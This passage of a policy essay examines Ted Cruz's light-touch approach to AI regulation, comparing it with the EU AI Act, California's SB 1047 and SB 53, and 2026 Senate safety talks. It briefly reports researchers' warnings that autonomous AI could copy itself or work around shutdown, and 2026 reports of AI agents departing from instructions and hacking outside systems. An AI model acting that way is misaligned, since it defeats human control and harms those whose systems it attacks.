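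The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT. Their developers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It does not need the Commission's approval to release the model.

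These general-purpose duties began to apply in August 2025. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other European safety laws already cover. Cruz can fairly take the delay as a sign that Europe's timetable was too demanding. But because the high-risk duties have not taken effect, they can have held back European AI so far only by making companies spend money or hesitate in advance. Kraus notes that the act also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, a policy Cruz wants for America.

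### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In June 2025, Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation that California had passed legislation with a "crippling effect on American AI" and that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it because it was "so left wing". Cruz did not name the bill, but he was almost certainly referring to SB 1047. In his op-ed that September, he criticized AI laws in California and Colorado only in general terms.

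The bill had little to do with the usual left-right disputes. It aimed to prevent uses of AI such as cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*). Musk, by then a Trump supporter, backed it, and its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, even called it "light-touch" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Cruz's political complaint better fits Colorado's law, which concerns discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. He said that law "turns AI into the left's DEI police."

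SB 1047 would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million, along with some expensive modifications of those models. Before training, developers would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down fully. According to The Verge's report on the bill's passage, they would also have had to test whether a model could cause or enable "a critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks or crimes, or comparably grave harm. Developers would have had a duty to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it.

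Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it regulated models by size and cost, when a smaller model in a sensitive setting might be more dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, and Sen. Scott Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed. According to a release from Wiener's office, SB 53 writes the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law.

SB 53 relies on disclosure. The largest developers must publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risk. Developers of frontier models must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers, but it doesn't require a shutdown switch or forbid the release of a dangerous model.

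| Rules | Who must comply | Maximum fine for developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly developers of AI for listed uses | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Same | In effect since August 2025 |
| SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | Vetoed in 2024 |
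| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | $1 million per violation | In effect since January 2026 |

Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $100 million on computation could have been fined up to $10 million for a first violation, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53, the fine for a single violation is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Neither bill created a licensing system. But SB 1047 could have delayed or blocked a release, so Cruz had more reason to object to it than to SB 53.

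### Do such rules protect large companies?

Complying with a rule often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system of the kind the AI Act requires would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. That expense would be negligible for Google but could pay for several employees at a startup. The AI Act partly compensates by capping fines for small companies at the lower of the two amounts in the table, but this does not reduce the cost of complying.

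Europe's privacy law, GDPR, provides some evidence for Cruz's claim that a broad rule can help the largest companies, even when it is meant to restrain them. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside technology vendors for advertising and other services. In the week after GDPR took effect, vendor use fell by 15 percent for European visitors. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and market concentration rose by 17 percent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect disappeared by the end of 2018, but the effect among advertising vendors persisted.

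For AI, Kraus cites a 2025 survey in which 59 percent of small European technology businesses developing AI said that government regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44 percent of American developers. A trade association commissioned the survey, and such groups often lobby against regulation. The companies also judged the cause of their own delays. Many American developers reported delays without an AI Act, and the 15-point gap could reflect any of the differences between the two places. Since the survey covers only small businesses, it can't show whether regulation hurts them more than it hurts large ones.

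Most small developers would have avoided SB 1047's direct costs because they could not spend $100 million training a model. But the bill might have hurt them indirectly. Many startups build on models that larger companies release for anyone to download and modify, and critics feared that liability would make those companies stop releasing them. This concern about access to technology is reasonable, but it is not evidence that large developers would have welcomed the bill.

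Most of the large AI companies fought the California bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that it would slow progress and that the federal government should handle AI regulation, according to The Verge's report on the veto. A coalition representing Amazon, Meta and Google warned that it would "hamstring innovation", and Google thanked Newsom for the veto. Among the leading developers, only Anthropic came close to supporting the bill. After it was amended, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs." If large companies had been using fear to obtain protective rules, as Cruz alleged that July, they would probably have supported the bill.

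Altman's 2023 testimony gives Cruz's charge better support. He told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing powerful models, which could well have protected OpenAI from new competitors. But at a May 2025 hearing, Altman and the other witnesses agreed with Cruz that European-style regulation would be disastrous.

Anthropic fits the accusation better, since it has publicized the dangers of AI and endorsed SB 53. Wiener's office said that law would "establish a level playing field", meaning competitors must bear costs that companies like Anthropic had already accepted. Anthropic could gain from that, though mainly against other large developers. But a commercial motive would not make its warnings false. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists, supported SB 1047 although neither worked for a company it would have covered.

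### From patchwork to moratorium

The argument about small companies is stronger when many states write different rules. A startup selling nationwide may need lawyers to compare dozens of laws, even if each is modest. Cruz counted more than a thousand state AI bills in 2025. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, warned that such a patchwork would "strangle innovation & crush startups", in a statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*.

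Cruz's remedy was the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. Under the Senate version, states could draw on a new $500 million AI infrastructure fund only if they did not regulate AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said a loophole put all $42 billion in broadband money at risk. Even Texas might have lost funding, because Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a broad AI law.

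Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation that any Republican who voted to remove the moratorium would be giving "a massive gift to communist China". The main Republican objection was about state power. Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which guards musicians against AI imitations of their voices. Cruz said the moratorium exempted the act because the act applied to everyone and did not single out AI. Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skremetti, answered that the definitions were so broad that the law remained at risk.

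After his compromise with Blackburn collapsed, Cruz himself joined the 99-to-1 majority that removed the moratorium in July 2025. Claims Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI 'Sandbox' to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025) notes the defeat. Kraus writes that supporters of preemption then tried to add it to the annual defense bill, and that when this failed, Trump ordered federal agencies to act against state laws that "threaten to stymie innovation."

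## Whether AI is enough like the early internet

Cruz's account of the 1990s can guide Congress on AI only if AI resembles the early internet in the ways that matter for regulation. In 2023 and 2024, he gave most of his reasons for thinking it does. He argued that AI is computer code, that past panics about new machines faded, that existing law already covers the harms, and that the gravest dangers were "all theoretical."

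### Code, panics and existing law

In a 2023 subcommittee statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz said that AI "is not a murderous robot" and that humans "are responsible for where and how AI is used". People write the software that trains an AI model, but the model's behavior comes from training on huge amounts of data, not from line-by-line instructions like a web browser's. Developers test a finished model partly to find out what it can do. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, also take steps their users never specified. A court can still hold someone responsible for harm, but that person may not have foreseen it.

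In September 2025, Cruz said AI would be "even more transformative than the internet" and would "change everything about how we live our lives", according to the Senate Commerce Committee. If he is right, AI might still deserve light rules, but its resemblance to the internet is a weaker reason for them.

Cruz includes automobiles among his examples of past panics, and he is right that people adapted to them, though partly through driver's licenses, traffic law and, from 1966, federal safety standards for new cars. He also omits warnings that proved correct. Public health experts warned against leaded gasoline in the 1920s, and the United States did not finish removing it from ordinary cars until 1996.

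The argument that existing law already applies to AI is stronger. "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI", Cruz said at the hearing on September 10, 2025, in remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee. A lender that discriminates by algorithm still breaks civil rights law, and a scammer who uses a cloned voice still commits fraud. But Cruz has not always welcomed enforcement of existing law against AI companies. In the 2023 statement, he asked for existing laws to apply "as written", then called the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI "a clear abuse of authority."

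Existing law works least well against very large harms. A lawsuit deters a company only up to the value of what it can lose. If a developer worth $10 billion caused $1 trillion in damage, victims could recover at most 1 percent of their losses from the developer, which would have little financial reason to guard against the other 99 percent. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes letting courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, and requiring developers to carry insurance. This proposal keeps Cruz's preference for courts over regulators, but it would change the law considerably.

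### What safety researchers think is different

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, directly compared AI with the internet era in a 2023 New York Times essay written with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. "Social media was the first contact between A.I. and humanity, and humanity lost", they wrote. They meant that fairly primitive algorithms for choosing what people see had already damaged mental health and politics, and that society should not repeat the experiment with more capable systems.

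Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty other researchers give more technical reasons in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), though they do not discuss Cruz or the Clinton years. They expect companies to build systems that plan and act in the world by themselves, and they warn that people could irreversibly lose control of such systems. Unlike a harmful website, an autonomous system could copy itself or work around attempts to stop it.

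They also worry that governments will act too slowly. Governments took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and for AI, they write, "decades could be too long." They want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future models and to halt development if a model shows worrying abilities. Cruz has opposed licensing since 2023.

Another difference is that anyone with a computer could start a website in 1996, but only a few companies can train the most advanced AI models. Rules that applied only to those companies would not directly burden Thierer's founder in a garage, though they might do so indirectly, as critics of SB 1047 feared.

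### How light-touch advocates reply

Thierer and his allies would allow some regulation of technology. In his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Thierer accepts precautionary rules where harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar exception in its statement for the 2023 hearing. It would allow regulation of specific uses "certain or highly likely to be catastrophic or irreversible". The Senate Commerce Committee released this excerpt alongside Cruz's remarks.

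Advocates and safety researchers therefore disagree mainly about how much proof to demand. Cato wants near certainty before the government acts. Someone who multiplies the size of a harm by its probability would act much sooner, because even a 1 percent chance of a million deaths means 10,000 expected deaths. The advocates can answer that nobody knows whether the chance is 1 percent or one in a million, and that this reasoning could justify almost any rule if the imagined disaster were vivid enough.

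The R Street Institute, where Thierer works, also uses the speed of AI development to argue against compulsory audits. It told the same hearing that some AI systems change weekly or even daily, so many audits would be obsolete before anyone finished them. This is a good objection to detailed checklists, but a weaker one to a general duty to take reasonable care, which a court could apply to whatever system exists at the time.

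The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the internet comparison more fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They class AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but took decades to spread because businesses and institutions had to reorganize around them. They expect AI to spread slowly for the same reason, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time to correct errors. They oppose concentrating AI in a few licensed companies and prefer to strengthen society's defenses. But they favor transparency and incident reporting, which go beyond what Cruz wanted in 2025.

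### An economic model of when to go slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman asked how fast a society should adopt a promising technology that might prove dangerous. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will cause a disaster, but each year without one makes it seem less likely. If a disaster occurs, it damages the sectors that use the new technology, and some of them can't switch back to the old one.

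They find that society should adopt the technology gradually at first and faster as it learns more. They also find that, if damage rises in proportion to the productivity gains, faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly. A simplified version of the trade-off shows why. Using the technology this year instead of waiting makes sense only if

b > p × q × L

Here b is this year's benefit, p is the chance of a disaster during the year, q is the chance that users cannot switch back, and L is the present value of the losses if they can't. If the yearly loss starts at D and grows at rate g, and people discount the future at rate r, then L = D ÷ (r − g).

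Suppose p is 2 percent, q is 50 percent, r is 5 percent, and D is twice b. If g is 2 percent, L is about 67 times b and the expected loss is about 0.67b, so society should go ahead. If g is 4 percent, L is 200 times b and the expected loss is 2b, so it should wait. The faster growth triples the possible loss without changing this year's benefit.

Cruz's case holds in this model if q is zero, meaning users can always switch back. The expected loss then disappears, and society can adopt the technology everywhere and retreat at the first sign of disaster. Most websites in the 1990s fit that description fairly well. Cruz could also object that the model leaves out foreign rivals. If China would build the same technology and cause the same disaster anyway, an American delay would give up the benefit without reducing the danger.

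Cruz's critics can also cite Acemoglu and Lensman, who argue that companies adopt a technology too quickly when they don't pay for all the damage they cause. But they also find that a uniform tax on the technology generally cannot fix the problem, because some sectors are riskier than others. This supports Cruz's preference for targeted rules, though not his demand that rules wait until harm has occurred.

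### The evidence from 2026

By 2026, AI hacking had become a practical danger. In April, Anthropic limited its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Those organizations used it to secure their own software. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. By September, there were also reports of AI agents departing from human instructions and hacking outside systems, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026).

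Cruz's supporters can point out that Anthropic held back the model though no law required it to. Two months later, it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards. But a competitor could legally have released a similar model immediately. The harm from most hacking is easier to repair than the harm from a pandemic, since companies can patch software and restore data from backups. So q is fairly low for an ordinary cyberattack, though an attack on a hospital or a power grid can kill people.

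For biology, the best experiment gives Cruz some support. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment suggests that written advice does not replace practical skill.

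However, the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. So few people in either group finished the core set that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about those available at the end of 2026. The trial also did not test whether AI helps trained biologists, who may be more dangerous than novices.

### What early internet policy left undone

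Some of the internet's harms appeared only after the light-touch period that Cruz admires. At a 2023 Senate hearing, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said that Congress had failed to respond in time to social media and should act on AI before its dangers became real. There is good evidence of at least one such harm. Facebook opened to American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, compared students who had access with students who did not yet have it, and found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health.

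Cruz agrees that Congress has more to do here. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, his Kids Off Social Media Act would ban accounts for children under 13, ban algorithmic recommendations for those under 17, and require schools that receive federal money to block social media on campus. Children had used social media for well over a decade before he proposed the bill. He can argue that this is how light touch should work, with a narrow law after a specific harm becomes clear, but such a long delay is harmful even when later laws can limit the damage, and it would be much worse if the harm were irreversible.

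### The Senate talks of September 2026

In September 2026, Cruz was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, who had written the Take It Down Act with him. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week.

Most of what is known about the draft comes from unnamed Senate aides and lobbyists, who told Rozen that AI developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. In *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Rozen also reported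 that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send auditors to test products.

These terms may not be Cruz's own. His public description was narrower, saying on X that he was working on legislation to "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats." Even this was a marked change from 2023, when he mocked "Terminator-style fearmongering about AI building a weapon of mass destruction."

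The bill's history also conflicts somewhat with Cruz's earlier position. Aides said it built on legislation that Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The Commerce Committee approved that legislation in July 2024. At the same meeting, Cruz accused the committee of taking "the first steps following the Europeans to heavy-handed AI regulation", according to remarks the committee published, though he did not single out the Thune-Klobuchar bill.

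Congress faced pressure both to regulate AI and to leave it alone. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned, publicly warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and leaders of some of the largest AI companies were calling for slower development. Thune said Congress could guard against the most serious threats without hurting America's position in the race. But President Trump called the alarm a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves.

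By September 29 the talks had stalled. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said in Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). He said any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November elections, and added, "I'm frustrated by that."

### Cruz's objection to the Warner bill

On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. This procedure fails if any senator objects, and Cruz did. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that Warner would continue to press for the bill.

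The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), developers of frontier models would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

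Cruz said he shared the safety concerns but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges," and he said any federal standard for advanced AI must also deal with the "patchwork of state laws." He again raised the race with China and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner."

Cruz's objection to haste was reasonable, since unanimous consent would have skipped debate and amendments. His complaint about the Commerce Department is harder to assess, because the draft from his own talks might also have given the commerce secretary considerable power. Judges could stop an administration from blocking a model for political reasons, but they might also slow the response to an urgent danger. Cruz's SANDBOX Act gives judges no express role when the White House overrules an agency.

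### After the midterms

Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee in January 2027. Democrats gained four Senate seats in November, giving them a majority of at least 51 to 49, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). The majority party chooses committee chairs, mainly by seniority, as Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate* explains. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee before Cruz, is the obvious candidate to replace him.

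Cantwell opposes a light-touch approach. In October she published a framework that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set standards for frontier models, and have the government and outside groups test the models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) notes that she was not part of the talks with Thune. Cruz will still have influence in the minority, since most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

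*Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Congress still had no consensus bill in late November. When Cruz defended Nvidia on his podcast in December, he again focused on the race with China.

### Does the bill fit the 1990s model?

A law limited to biological and nuclear threats would fit Cruz's preference for narrow statutes. It would affect few companies and come close to the exception that Thierer and Cato allow for catastrophic harm. But it would not meet his usual condition that the harm be proven. The Take It Down Act responded to thousands of existing victims, whereas nobody has yet used AI to cause a biological or nuclear catastrophe.

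A power to block models would be a larger departure, although it would not necessarily mean prior approval. Under the system that aides described, a company could apparently release a model unless the government blocked it, and could then challenge that decision in court. In practice, the system may come closer to prior approval if companies start asking for clearance to avoid a costly ban.

The 1990s do offer one precedent for such control, though Cruz doesn't cite it. For most of the decade, the Clinton administration required a license to export strong encryption software because it feared that criminals and hostile governments would use it. Netscape had to offer foreign users a browser with weaker encryption. The administration largely abandoned the policy in 2000, after foreign companies had begun selling their own strong encryption. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still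 exploit the weak versions, which many websites still supported. Even the Clinton White House made an exception to light touch for code it considered dangerous, and the result gives Cruz a reason to be wary of the power he was negotiating over.
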